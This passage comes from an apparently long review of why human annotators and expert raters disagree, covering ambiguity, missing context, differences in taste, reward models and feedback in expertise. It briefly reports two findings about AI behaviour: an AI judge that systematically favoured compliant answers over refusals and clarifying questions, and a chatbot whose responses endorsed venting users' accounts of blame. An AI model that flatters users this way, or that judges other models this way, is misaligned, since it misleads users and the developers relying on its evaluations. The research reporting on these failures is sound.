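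Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, supplied the missing information. Linguists collected ambiguous sentences and wrote out each possible reading, and nine crowdworkers labelled the original and rewritten versions. One premise was "John and Anna are married", and the hypothesis was that they are not a couple. Five workers labelled the hypothesis "undecided" and four "false". When the premise stated that John and Anna were married to each other, all nine answered "false". When it stated only that both were married, seven answered "undecided" and two "true". Across all the ambiguous examples, agreement (kappa) rose from 0.12 for the original versions to 0.67 for the rewritten ones.

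That is a much larger effect than most changes to guidelines produce. But Liu, Wu and colleagues chose examples for their ambiguity, so we can't infer from the rise how much ordinary disagreement ambiguity causes. The linguists also worded each rewrite to support a particular label.

The two studies suggest different views of the raters. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) builds on Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's work and treats disagreement as an intrinsic property of populations. Liu, Wu and colleagues reply that individual raters can usually see several readings. On average, 93.7% of their workers accepted every true reading of a sentence as possible. If so, two "camps" may consist of people who understand the sentence in the same two ways but had to choose one label. However, the workers were lenient and also accepted 46.7% of the decoys,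 which were machine-made paraphrases that often changed the sentence's meaning slightly.

Missing information is also hard to separate from loose rules. In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) sorted disputed items into ten categories, some about the meaning of the sentences, some about the guidelines and some about annotators' habits. In one item, the Mughal Prime Minister is Nur Jahan's father in the premise and her husband in the hypothesis. Of 100 annotators, 24 answered "true", 45 "undetermined" and 31 "false". The sentences conflict only if both refer to the same period in office, and the guidelines did not specify whether to assume this. Either a date in the text or a rule about that assumption would have settled the answer.

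Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, argue that researchers should concentrate on ambiguity in the text, because clearer instructions can fix ambiguity in the instructions. They concede that no established method distinguishes the two kinds of ambiguity from each other or from annotators' habits. When a vote is split, a developer can still write out the possible readings and ask again, as Liu, Wu and colleagues did.

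### Giving judges of chatbot answers the missing context

Malaviya and colleagues tried a similar remedy on chatbot answers. Language models wrote follow-up questions and possible replies for each underspecified query. For someone planning a trip to Switzerland, for example, these covered budget and interests. Three people then judged each pair of answers. Some saw only the query, while others also saw a set of follow-up questions and replies. In a third condition, the chatbots also had this context when they wrote their answers. The table shows the average share of votes that matched the majority.

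| Chatbots compared | No context | Judges have context | Judges and chatbots have context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 66.0% | 71.3% | 74.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71.3% | 74.0% | 74.3% |

Agreement rose in all six comparisons with the first column, but only the rise from 66.0% to 74.7% was statistically significant. With three judges, at least two votes will usually match by chance. If the judges had voted at random and called a tie one time in ten, about 69% of votes would have matched the majority. Without context, then, people agreed about as often as random voters would, and with context they agreed slightly more often.

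Even this small gain may not come entirely from the context. Judges who had the context checked each answer against every condition in it before giving an overall preference, so they had a checklist as well as the missing facts. When one answer met more of the conditions than the other, agreement was between 77% and 83%.

The chatbots in each pair also ranked close together on a public leaderboard, so their answers may have been too similar for judges to separate even with context. When both chatbots had the context, the majority verdict was a tie more often; for Claude and Llama, ties rose from 4% to 20%. The missing facts seem to explain part of the disagreement on these queries, but a good deal remained after judges had those facts.

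### Physicians grading medical chatbots

The largest body of evidence on missing information comes from Borgohain and Mariathas' February 2026 study of HealthBench data. Each case combines a conversation, a response and one of 34 criteria. The 186 physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases and marked the criterion as met 77% of the time. Two physicians who marked the criterion as met at random 77% of the time would disagree on about 35% of cases, so the observed rate corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.36.

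Borgohain and Mariathas first split the variance in the marks (1 for met, 0 for not met) into parts due to the physician, the criterion and everything else.

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The physicians' small share of the variance means that few were much stricter or more lenient than the rest. Seven had unusual marking patterns, but removing their votes lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for each physician's reading of each criterion, it accounted for roughly 8% of the variance. That is about half the share previously attributed to the criterion, and more than three times the share for general leniency.

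The remainder mixes pattern and occasion noise with real differences between good and bad responses, and the disagreement rate allows a rough estimate of how large those differences are. If physicians pass a case with probability $p$, two of them disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, while the variance of a single mark is $p(1-p)$. The variance within cases is therefore half the disagreement rate:

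$$\frac{0.225}{2} \approx 0.113$$

Subtracting the 0.0043 for leniency leaves about 0.108, so noise accounts for roughly 60% of the total variance rather than 82%. It is still by far the largest component. The other 22 points are differences between cases that physicians broadly agreed about.

The features of a case explain very little of this noise. Disagreement was between 19% and 30% in all seven of HealthBench's groups of cases, and no two of 26 medical specialties differed reliably. HealthBench's own theme and category labels explained almost none of the remaining variation. Criteria with more evaluative wording produced slightly more disagreement, but wording, criterion length and response length together explained only 1.2% of the variation. Simple text features predicted disagreement only a little better than guessing.

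### Missing facts and uncertain medicine

Missing information was one of the few exceptions. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some HealthBench conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Uncertainty is "reducible" if context is missing or the wording is ambiguous, so that a further question could help, and "irreducible" if medical knowledge is unsettled.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
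|---|---|---|
| Some reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% |
| Only irreducible | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |

The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high with reducible uncertainty as with none. For irreducible uncertainty, the odds ratio was 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25). In a second set of labels, disagreement was also more common in cases that lacked context (35.3%) than in cases that had enough (25.8%). Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that missing information is the best-supported cause of disagreement, ahead of genuine medical ambiguity.

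The contrast depends on what the physicians were grading. The cases in the table have a pooled disagreement rate of 19.2%, the same rate Borgohain and Mariathas report for HealthBench's "hedging" group, so these are probably the same cases. If so, the physicians were grading how well a response handled uncertainty, and most of them did not have to resolve the medical question themselves.

If trials have not settled whether a drug helps a certain kind of patient, two physicians might differ on whether to prescribe it and still agree that a chatbot should have admitted the doubt. In that case, the 13.4% would show only that physicians can recognise an honest answer to an unsettled question. When a fact is missing, a chatbot can reasonably ask for it or give advice for each possibility. Physicians may disagree about which is better, and this could account for some of the 28.0%. To test the effect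 of unsettled medical questions directly, researchers would have to ask physicians what they themselves would recommend.

Physicians also assigned the labels by consensus, so conversations may have gone unlabeled when they could not agree whether the medicine was unsettled. One would expect the most disagreement in those conversations. The word "irreducible" also has no standard definition. In *ClinAlign* (2026), a taxonomy for medical questions, uncertainty is irreducible if resolving it takes an examination, a test or a visit. Uncertainty due to a missing blood test would therefore count as irreducible, although it plainly comes from missing information.

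The labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. This is compatible with a doubling of the odds of disagreement, because physicians still agreed on 72% of the cases with reducible uncertainty. The number of graders also limits what any label could explain. Exactly two physicians graded 94% of HealthBench cases, and two physicians will agree half the time even on a case that divides physicians evenly.

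The 3% figure may understate the practical effect. If supplying the missing facts lowered the disagreement rate in the first row to the 13.2% in the last row, about 510 of the 1,640 disagreements in these cases (31%) would disappear. This assumes that missing facts cause the whole difference, but the conversations may differ in other ways. The study did not test this by supplying the missing facts and asking physicians to grade the cases again. Malaviya and colleagues did add context in their experiment, and the gain was modest.

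### Borderline answers

HealthBench physicians also disagreed most about responses of middling quality. Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by the share of marks that were passes, and found that disagreement was 38.5% when this share was below half and 1.9% when it was above 94%.

Much of the peak in disagreement at middling quality is arithmetic. If each physician has a chance $p$ of passing a case, two physicians disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 50% when $p$ is 50% and zero when $p$ is 100%. Any set of yes-or-no marks will show this peak, whatever the reason for the differences. The measures of quality and disagreement also use the same votes, so with two graders, one pass and one fail put a case exactly in the middle and count as a disagreement.

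Borgohain and Mariathas therefore recalculated quality without the case in question. The share of variation that quality explained fell from 8.3% to 3.0%, and they regard the remaining 3.0% as a genuine effect. The recalculation avoids counting the same vote twice but does not remove the peak that the formula produces. It shows that a response with mixed marks on other cases is more likely to get a mixed mark on this one. An independent measure of quality, such as whether the medical facts in the response are correct, would be a better test.

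### Searching for faults that nobody has listed

HealthBench physicians judged one stated criterion at a time, so their disagreement can't come from an unbounded search for faults. Eye screening allows a comparison between a search for listed signs and a more open one. In *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers*, Liu, Rajamanickam and colleagues (2019) had an optometrist, a general ophthalmologist and a retina specialist read the same retinal photographs from people with diabetes. The readers looked for specific signs of diabetic damage. They also reported any other eye disease that needed a referral, such as glaucoma, and chose how soon the patient should be seen.

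On the 65 cases that all three readers considered readable, average pairwise agreement was 88% on whether there was any diabetic damage to the retina, 87% on its severity and 99% on swelling at the centre of the retina, but only 61% on other eye disease. For early referral, Liu, Rajamanickam and colleagues report an average of 66%, although their three pairwise figures (51%, 45% and 74%) average 57%.

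This fits the view that open searches cause disagreement, but agreement on the listed signs was also easier to reach. Each reader found the swelling in only 2 or 3 of the 100 cases, so they were almost bound to agree on most of them. For the two pairs that included the retina specialist, agreement on positive findings alone, the measure that Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed, was 0.20 and 0.15 for any diabetic damage and 0.21 and 0.22 for other eye disease. The readers apparently found it just as hard to agree that a listed sign was present as to agree that another eye disease was, at least when the damage was mild.

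The pairwise figures also imply that the optometrist reported other disease in a little over half of the cases, the general ophthalmologist in about a third and the retina specialist in about 6%. The optometrist flagged nearly all of the few cases the specialist flagged, plus about thirty others. If the readers had noticed different faults, their lists should have overlapped less. They seem to have differed mainly in their threshold for reporting something, which is level noise. An open question may encourage this because it does not specify how serious a finding must be to report.

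Training is another possible cause. All three readers had completed a course on diabetic damage, which may have given them a shared standard for the listed signs but not for the rest. On ten cases that appeared twice, two of the readers repeated their own verdict on other disease only 60% of the time, although ten cases are too few for a reliable estimate.

The readers also disagreed about when information was missing. The general ophthalmologist considered 27% of the 100 cases unreadable, the optometrist 17% and the retina specialist 3%. A developer who asks raters to flag items with too little context should expect some disagreement about the flags too.

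## The view that raters disagree because they want different things

Raters can have clear instructions and all the relevant facts and still prefer different answers. For example, a user asked a chatbot whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was 356 words long and covered style, personal preference and other factors, while the other explained in 53 words that it depends on the person. Annotators disagreed about which was better, and neither side seems to have made a mistake.

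On this view, raters disagree because their tastes or values differ. They should then disagree often when a rating depends on preference, such as how long a response should be or what tone it should take, and rarely when it depends on fact. More information or discussion should do little to reduce the disagreement, because nobody has made a mistake.

### Perspectivism

Perspectivism is the view that many split votes are legitimate and that developers should keep them in the data instead of replacing them with the majority's label. Aroyo and Welty (2015) made an early case for it in *Truth Is a Lie*. They asked crowdworkers how two medical terms in a sentence were related. In one sentence, patients given a contrast agent showed signs of a skin and organ disease. Some workers labelled the disease a side effect of the agent and others labelled the agent the cause of the disease, and Aroyo and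 Welty thought both readings reasonable. They concluded that disagreement is "not noise but signal", because it shows which sentences are vague.

They also object to detailed guidelines, which they think raise agreement by making annotators choose labels they may not believe. Under one rulebook, annotators had to treat geographical relations as static, so a sentence saying that Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital" counted as placing her in the capital.

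These examples involve ambiguous sentences and badly drawn categories. A worker who chooses "cause" when a colleague chooses "side effect" does not want anything different. Perspectivists tend to group such cases with differences of taste, and Plank's term "human label variation" covers both. The grouping does little harm if the aim is to preserve votes, but it matters more for predicting disagreement, because one extra sentence can settle an ambiguity but is unlikely to change what somebody likes.

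In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) distinguish weak perspectivism from strong perspectivism. A weak perspectivist collects many opinions and combines them into one label, while a strong perspectivist keeps all the labels through training and testing. They place tasks on a spectrum from subjective to objective and argue that no task lies at either end. In one study they cite, even doctors grading slides of ovarian cancer agreed with a kappa of only 0.25.

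They argue on ethical grounds that a majority vote makes the majority's opinion look like objective advice and silences people with a minority view. They also note that their approach requires more raters (they recommend at least 12 for a yes-or-no question) and training methods that can use several labels, and that models are harder to test without a single correct answer.

Plank adds the practical argument that discarding items with low agreement wastes data and can make the resulting model worse. Xu and colleagues go further and treat the variety of human judgements as valuable whether or not it improves a model. They compare a preference dataset to a survey, whose respondents should represent the people it is about. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research from seven venues, call the usual practice a "consensus trap".

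A developer can accept the advice to keep every vote without believing that most disagreement is legitimate. Whether it is legitimate is an empirical question, and *Diverging Preferences* provides the most direct evidence on chatbot responses.

### Why annotators prefer different responses

Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual annotators' votes for two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, that had previously been released with only combined labels. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses and judged one slightly or significantly better, or called a tie. HelpSteer2 annotators scored each response separately, so Zhang and colleagues counted a one-point difference between an annotator's two scores as a slight preference and a difference of two or more points as a significant one.

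A pair counted as diverging if annotators preferred different responses, unless all of them reported only ties or slight preferences. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Most of these pairs did not have strong preferences on both sides. In the test data, annotators significantly preferred opposite responses in 74 of 500 MultiPref pairs (15%) and 69 of 576 HelpSteer2 pairs (12%).

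Zhang and colleagues then read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. The categories' shares add up to about 160% because a pair can have several causes.

| Cause | What the annotators disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | Which reading of the request to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Length | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
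| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much knowledge to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether a request is too harmful to answer | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the chatbot can do what the user asks | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Whether an answer is better than a refusal | 5% | 4% |
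| Two refusals | Which way of refusing is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | How much false or broken output matters | 14% | 24% |

To check the categories, three of the researchers independently coded 50 new pairs from each dataset. Kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, which is respectable given that two coders counted as agreeing only if they chose exactly the same set of causes. Krippendorff's alpha, which counted overlapping sets as partial agreement, was 0.68 and 0.62, respectively. The samples are small, so a figure such as 38% could easily be off by ten points.

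Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from "individual predilections" rather than annotators' errors. Their categories make this conclusion hard to avoid, because none covers an annotator who skimmed both responses or misunderstood the rating scale. The "errors" in the table are mistakes in the responses, such as two wrong answers to a number theory question, which annotators may miss or weigh differently. Xu and colleagues cite the study as showing that annotation error accounts for fewer than a quarter of the disagreements, but it did not measure annotators' carelessness.

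The coders also had to infer the annotators' reasons from the responses. Length is an obvious explanation for a split vote when one response is much longer, but annotators presumably also agree on many pairs that differ in length. Zhang and colleagues coded only the diverging pairs. To show whether a difference in length makes a split more likely, they would need to code the agreed pairs in the same way.

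Another result from the HelpSteer2 dataset does fit the explanation. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports almost no correlation (0.06) between how verbose a response was and how helpful annotators considered it. If some people like long answers and others dislike them, the two effects could cancel out and produce this result. The correlation would also be near zero if nobody cared about length, so it is weak evidence by itself.

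### Reward models on split pairs

A standard reward model gives each response a single number. Majority labels don't record how close each vote was, so a model trained on them cannot learn which pairs divided the annotators.

Training on every individual vote does not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry model both ways on MultiPref and recorded the average probability it gave to the response it scored higher.

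| Test pairs | Trained on majority labels | Trained on all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Diverging preferences | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Significant preferences on both sides | 0.82 | 0.69 |

Training on all votes makes the model less confident overall, but it remains about as confident on pairs that annotators disagree about as on pairs they agree about. The model gives each response a single number, which has to represent both how good the response is and how many people think so. Two responses should therefore get equal numbers whether everyone finds them equally good or annotators are evenly split over which is better.

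A distributional reward model predicts a spread as well as an average. In the version that Zhang and colleagues propose, the reward for response A follows a bell curve with mean $\mu_A$ and standard deviation $\sigma_A$. The difference between two rewards then has mean $\mu_A - \mu_B$ and variance

$$\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

where $\rho$ allows for the fact that annotators tend to judge similar responses alike. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 stands for a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 for a slight preference for A, and anything higher for a significant preference for A. Negative values work the same way for B. The researchers fit the means and spreads so that the predicted shares of these verdicts match the annotators' votes.

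Suppose the mean difference is 1 in favour of A. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the model predicts that 84% of annotators prefer A, most of them slightly, and that almost nobody prefers B. If the standard deviation is 3, it predicts that 57% prefer A and 31% prefer B, and that 20% of all annotators significantly prefer B. A model with one number per response cannot represent the difference between these two cases.

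Zhang and colleagues tested whether each kind of model could pick out contested pairs, on which annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions. Their measure was AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random contested pair above a random uncontested one. Guessing gives 0.5. Single-number models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. The bell-curve model scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and it predicted individual preferences as accurately as the standard models. A second distributional model, which predicts how many annotators will give each score from 1 to 5, reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2 but predicted preferences slightly less accurately.

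Even at 0.65, the model ranks the uncontested pair above the contested one about one time in three. The predicted spread also does not explain why people differ, because careless clicking widens it just as strong and opposite tastes do.

### Refusals

Refusals account for much of the difference between the two datasets. MultiPref includes prompts from a collection meant to test how chatbots handle harmful requests, while HelpSteer2 has hardly any disputes over refusals. In one MultiPref example, a user asked for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the United States government, and one response refused while the other supplied ideas. Raters who disagree here may understand the request the same way but differ over what a chatbot should do, much as people differ over offensive language.

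Annotators disagreed more often about which of two refusals was better (20% of diverging pairs) than about whether to refuse at all (5%). When a user asked why Latinos are privileged, for example, both responses rejected the premise, but one apologised and corrected the user more directly. Such disagreements are largely about manner. However, MultiPref may contain more pairs with two refusals, in which case these figures do not show that annotators find those pairs harder to agree on.

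AI judges, which developers often use instead of human raters, do not reflect these divisions. On MultiPref, Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge picked a winner in 74% of pairs where annotators diverged and 73% of pairs where they agreed. When annotators were divided between a response that complied and one that refused, the judge chose the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Among refusals, it favoured those that encouraged the user to seek professional help and marked down those that plainly said the model could not comply.

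An AI judge can penalise a developer for a deliberate policy, such as refusing whenever a substantial group of users would object to an answer. Zhang and colleagues used a distributional reward model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a public chatbot test. For 21 of them, some chatbots complied and others refused, and WildBench's AI judge always preferred the ones that complied. A chatbot asked for clarification on six of the prompts with unclear requests, and the judge preferred another response in five of those cases.

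### Style and accuracy on the same answers

If taste causes disagreement, raters should agree less about the style of an answer than about its accuracy. HelpSteer2 allows this comparison because its annotators scored each response for five attributes. The table shows the published kappas, which penalise large differences more than small ones, and the standard deviation of the scores. The last column is an estimate of the typical gap between two annotators' scores.

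| Attribute | Kappa | Standard deviation | Typical gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.79 | 1.27 | 0.82 |
| Correctness | 0.79 | 1.27 | 0.82 |
| Verbosity | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Coherence | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Complexity | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The kappas seem to support the taste explanation, but the gaps do not. This form of kappa compares the squared gap between annotators with the gap expected by chance, which is about twice the variance $\sigma^2$ of the scores. The typical gap is therefore

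$$\sqrt{2\sigma^2(1-\kappa)}$$

Annotators were no further apart on verbosity than on correctness. Kappa is higher for correctness mainly because the correctness scores varied more. Some responses were right and others badly wrong, while verbosity scores varied less and nearly all the responses were coherent. These estimates of the gaps between annotators are rough because the published standard deviations may describe averaged scores. If so, correcting for that would make all the gaps slightly larger, and the gaps for verbosity and correctness would be about equal.

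An annotator who likes long answers and one who hates them can also both score a response as verbose. Their tastes should appear in the helpfulness scores instead, but in the published data those scores had a correlation of 0.94 with the correctness scores. Taste may therefore explain less of the disagreement than the causes given by Zhang and colleagues suggest. However, Wang and colleagues had already removed the responses with the largest disagreements about helpfulness from the published data, and Zhang and colleagues put them back.

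In *LoCar* (2026), a test of voice assistants in cars, raters agreed well on whether an assistant used the right honorifics and on how it handled harmful questions. They agreed less on whether it was concise and on open-ended behaviour such as asking for clarification. Conciseness is close to a matter of taste, because a rater has to decide how much detail a driver wants to hear.

### Tone and empathy

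Several medical studies score chatbots on both empathy and accuracy, with mixed results. In *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, five raters graded 252 answers about diabetic kidney disease. The ICC for a single rating was slightly higher for accuracy (0.65) than for empathy (0.55).

In *Evaluating the Competence of AI Chatbots in Answering Patient-Oriented Frequently Asked Questions*, three raters judged answers about jaw surgery. Their kappa for clinical appropriateness was 0.93 and their ICC for empathy was 0.64, but these are different measures, so the gap means little. Their ICC for overall quality was only 0.34, so they agreed more about empathy than about how good the answers were as a whole. In *LLMs in Medical Education for Autism Caregivers*, raters agreed more on whether one chatbot's language was respectful of autistic people (0.91)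 than on its scientific accuracy (0.63). For another chatbot, they gave identical accuracy scores throughout and agreed less about the language (0.64).

So tone is not always harder to agree on than fact. What the raters have to look for seems to matter more. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three experts judge 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. The experts answered 21 questions drawn from four sets of criteria. Kappa was 0.77 for whether the supporter gave practical advice and 0.76 for whether the supporter tried to explore the other person's experiences, but only 0.29 for whether the response communicated an understanding of those experiences.

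Kumar and colleagues' explanation is that advice and questions are visible in the text, whereas raters have to guess at intentions and feelings. This does not account for all their results, because the experts also agreed relatively well on how far a response would make someone feel understood or validated, which requires a guess about feelings. The scores on that set of questions overlapped heavily, so the experts may have been agreeing on one general impression of warmth.

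In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) separate a response's tone from its agreement with the user, which is easily mistaken for tone. They studied GPT-5.6's responses to Reddit users who were venting or asking for advice. Two clinically trained raters scored 60 responses for how strongly they showed soothing (comforting the user), reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and endorsement (agreeing with the user's account of what happened or who was to blame).

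| Behaviour | Kappa | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.58 to 0.90 |
| Reframing | 0.69 | 0.39 to 0.85 |
| Endorsement | 0.40 | 0.04 to 0.64 |

The intervals are wide, so the true difference between soothing and endorsement could be small. Chi and colleagues deliberately included responses with both high and low endorsement, so a shortage of examples probably doesn't explain the low kappa.

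The raters had to decide whether a response contained endorsement, not whether endorsement was good, so differing values are not an obvious reason for their disagreement either. A warm response can accept that a user is hurt without accepting that the user's sister meant to hurt them, and the wording may leave unclear whether it accepts both. If the raters had also judged whether the chatbot should take the user's side, clinicians with different philosophies of treatment might have disagreed more.

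### Whether "taste" hides carelessness or an unclear question

Perspectivists accept that not every dissenting vote expresses a point of view. Basile and colleagues write that some of the variation may come from errors, inattention or negligence, and they call for methods to separate these from real subjectivity. This is difficult because a careless choice can look exactly like a real preference. An annotator who picks the 53-word answer about necklaces may like short answers, or may not have read the long one.

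A sincere preference can also depend on something the rater failed to notice. Chi and colleagues asked 94 members of the public to rate the same kind of responses, with about three people rating each. Their majority votes missed 12 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both trained raters identified. They also rated friend-style responses, which contained more endorsement, about as helpful as therapist-style ones (2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4). Some of them might have preferred the therapist style if they had noticed what was being endorsed in the friend-style responses.

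HelpSteer2 seems to provide evidence that unclear questions cause some of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues clarified points such as whether coherence covers earlier turns of a conversation and how to rate helpfulness when a request is unclear. They also added checks. Agreement (kappa) then rose from 0.47 to 0.71 for helpfulness and from 0.34 to 0.54 for verbosity. If fixed tastes had caused most of the original disagreement, clearer questions should not have helped this much.

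But other changes accompanied the clarifications. Wang and colleagues collected up to five annotations per response and kept the three that agreed most, and their contractor removed annotators who often disagreed with others. About half of all annotations had been removed by the end. This kind of selection raises agreement whatever the cause of the disagreement. If five people answer a yes-or-no question by tossing coins, at least three answers will always match, so keeping the three that agree most produces perfect agreement. The effect is weaker on a five-point scale but still present. A later step, which removed responses with large differences in helpfulness scores, raised kappa for helpfulness from 0.71 to 0.79 and for verbosity only from 0.54 to 0.55.

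Aroyo and Welty have a less drastic way of finding careless workers. They represent each worker's labels for a sentence as a list of zeros and ones, and compare it with the total of everybody else's labels by taking the cosine, a measure of similarity that here runs from 0 to 1. Suppose that 15 workers label a sentence, and that eight choose "treats", six choose "prevents" and one chooses "location". A worker in the group of six scores

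$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{8^2 + 5^2 + 1^2}} \approx 0.53$$

while the worker who chose "location" scores 0. Aroyo and Welty average these scores over many sentences, after leaving out the least clear ones. They treat a worker as unreliable only if that person consistently disagrees with the crowd and does not generally agree with any other worker either. They report that their measures of workers are more than 90% effective.

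This protects a sizeable minority, but an annotator with a rare and sincere taste would still look unreliable. Careless annotators can also agree with one another. If several save time by always choosing the longer response, they will look like a group with a shared taste for detail.

Asking the same annotators again after a few months would help, because people with a real preference should usually make the same choice. Annotators who always choose the longer response would also repeat their choices, so a developer would need to include some pairs in which the longer response is plainly wrong. Zhang and colleagues had no repeated votes, so it is unclear how many of their diverging pairs reflect real differences in taste.

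Taste and missing information can also combine to cause disagreement. If the user had asked for a brief answer about necklaces, even raters who enjoy detail would probably have chosen the short response, because they would have known that the user's taste was the one that counted. Many of the disputes about length, format and complexity may be of this kind, and a developer could reduce them by telling raters what the user wants. That would not settle a dispute about whether to help with the video game, because the user's wishes are already clear and the raters disagree about whether the chatbot should follow them.

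## The view that judges disagree where outcomes cannot correct them

Two people can disagree about whether a plan will work without differing in taste. Carrying out the plan and recording the result could settle the question. A person who makes hundreds of such judgements and soon learns how each one turned out can drop the habits that lead to mistakes. If everyone in the job gets the same corrections, their answers should move closer together.

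On this view, raters disagree when they never find out how their judgements turned out, because nothing corrects the standards they started with. Disagreement should be low on tasks with quick and clear results, such as predicting tomorrow's rain, and high when the result comes years later or never.

### Tasks on which experts do well

The idea comes from research on expert skill. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, tried to reconcile two bodies of research, one that found experts biased and error-prone and another that found them far better than novices. Shanteau's explanation was that the researchers had studied different jobs. The unfavourable results came mainly from experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and the favourable ones from experts on subjects that hold still, such as physicists. Shanteau listed characteristics of the tasks on which experts perform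 well or badly:

| Good performance | Poor performance |
|---|---|
| What the expert judges stays the same | What the expert judges keeps changing |
| Decisions about things | Decisions about behaviour |
| Experts agree on what they are judging | Experts disagree on what they are judging |
| More predictable problems | Less predictable problems |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
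| Repetitive tasks | Unique tasks |
| Feedback available | No feedback |
| Objective analysis available | Subjective analysis only |
| Problem splits into parts | Problem does not split into parts |
| Decision aids common | Decision aids rare |

The list is less useful for predicting disagreement than for predicting skill, because one of its ten characteristics is agreement among experts. Several of the others also tend to occur together. Repetitive and predictable tasks usually provide feedback too, so comparing occupations cannot show which characteristic matters.

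*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, gives two requirements for skilled intuition. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning observable signs with a stable relationship to what happens later. The person must also have a chance to learn those cues, through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

Nurses in one neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could recognise infants with dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive, and they then learned from the tests whether they had been right. Stock traders fail the first condition, because if public information predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Psychotherapists and intelligence analysts often fail the second, at least in long-term judgements, because they learn about their failures late and from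 ambiguous evidence.

The conditions apply to tasks, not whole professions. Shanteau lists nurses, physicians and auditors among both the occupations that perform well and those that perform poorly. An auditor may be skilled at checking accounts receivable and much worse at recognising signs of fraud.

### From skill to agreement

Both accounts explain why people become skilled. If feedback makes everyone accurate, they must also agree, because all their answers are close to the truth, but people can agree without being skilled. Stewart, Roebber and Bosart (1997), in *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment*, found that weather forecasters, for example, predicted temperature and precipitation very accurately and agreed closely.

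However, people can agree without any skill. Nobody can predict the toss of a fair coin, but almost everyone would put the chance of heads at 50%. A lack of feedback should cause disagreement only when people think they see useful cues and rely on different ones.

People can also learn from other people's feedback. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, point out that medical students do not have to discover treatments by trial and error, because they are taught the results of thousands of earlier studies. Two doctors with the same training may therefore agree on a question even if neither has learned the outcome of such a case.

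Feedback can even make experts disagree more if they get it only on the options they choose. *Experts learn to disagree* (2022) shows this in a mathematical model of experts who learn from experience. For example, one of two equally good doctors might happen to operate on the first few patients while the other prescribes drugs. Each gets better at the treatment they use and sees it succeed. After some years they recommend different treatments for the same patient, and both can point to good results.

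In the model, top-down interventions that reduced disagreement also made the experts' overall results worse. Results improved when customers could choose among the experts, because the cases each expert received then matched the skill that expert was developing. The experts are simulated, so the model shows that feedback can increase disagreement among experts, but not how often it does.

### Judging what would have happened otherwise

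Judges can never get feedback on some judgements, such as counterfactual ones. A counterfactual judgement is about what would have happened if someone had acted differently, for example whether a patient who died would have lived if a doctor had ordered a scan a day earlier.

Larrick and Feiler describe a milder version of the problem, in which managers learn how well the people they hire perform but not how the candidates they rejected would have done. A manager who hires only graduates of famous universities cannot find out whether that preference is justified, but could still learn something by hiring a few people from elsewhere.

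No such experiment is possible for a single patient, who received one course of treatment and died. A reviewer who says a scan would have saved the patient will never be proved right or wrong. Reviewing a thousand such cases therefore provides practice without feedback, so Kahneman and Klein's second condition fails completely. The first is also in doubt, because a cue is valid only if it correlates with an outcome, and nobody can observe the outcome here.

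Clinical trials and experience with similar patients give doctors indirect evidence of how often early treatment saves lives. Two reviewers can know these averages and still disagree about whether early treatment would have saved a particular patient. Their own experience may also be limited, because doctors often never learn what happened to the patients they treated, as *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* (2023) notes.

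### Harm and preventability in the same records

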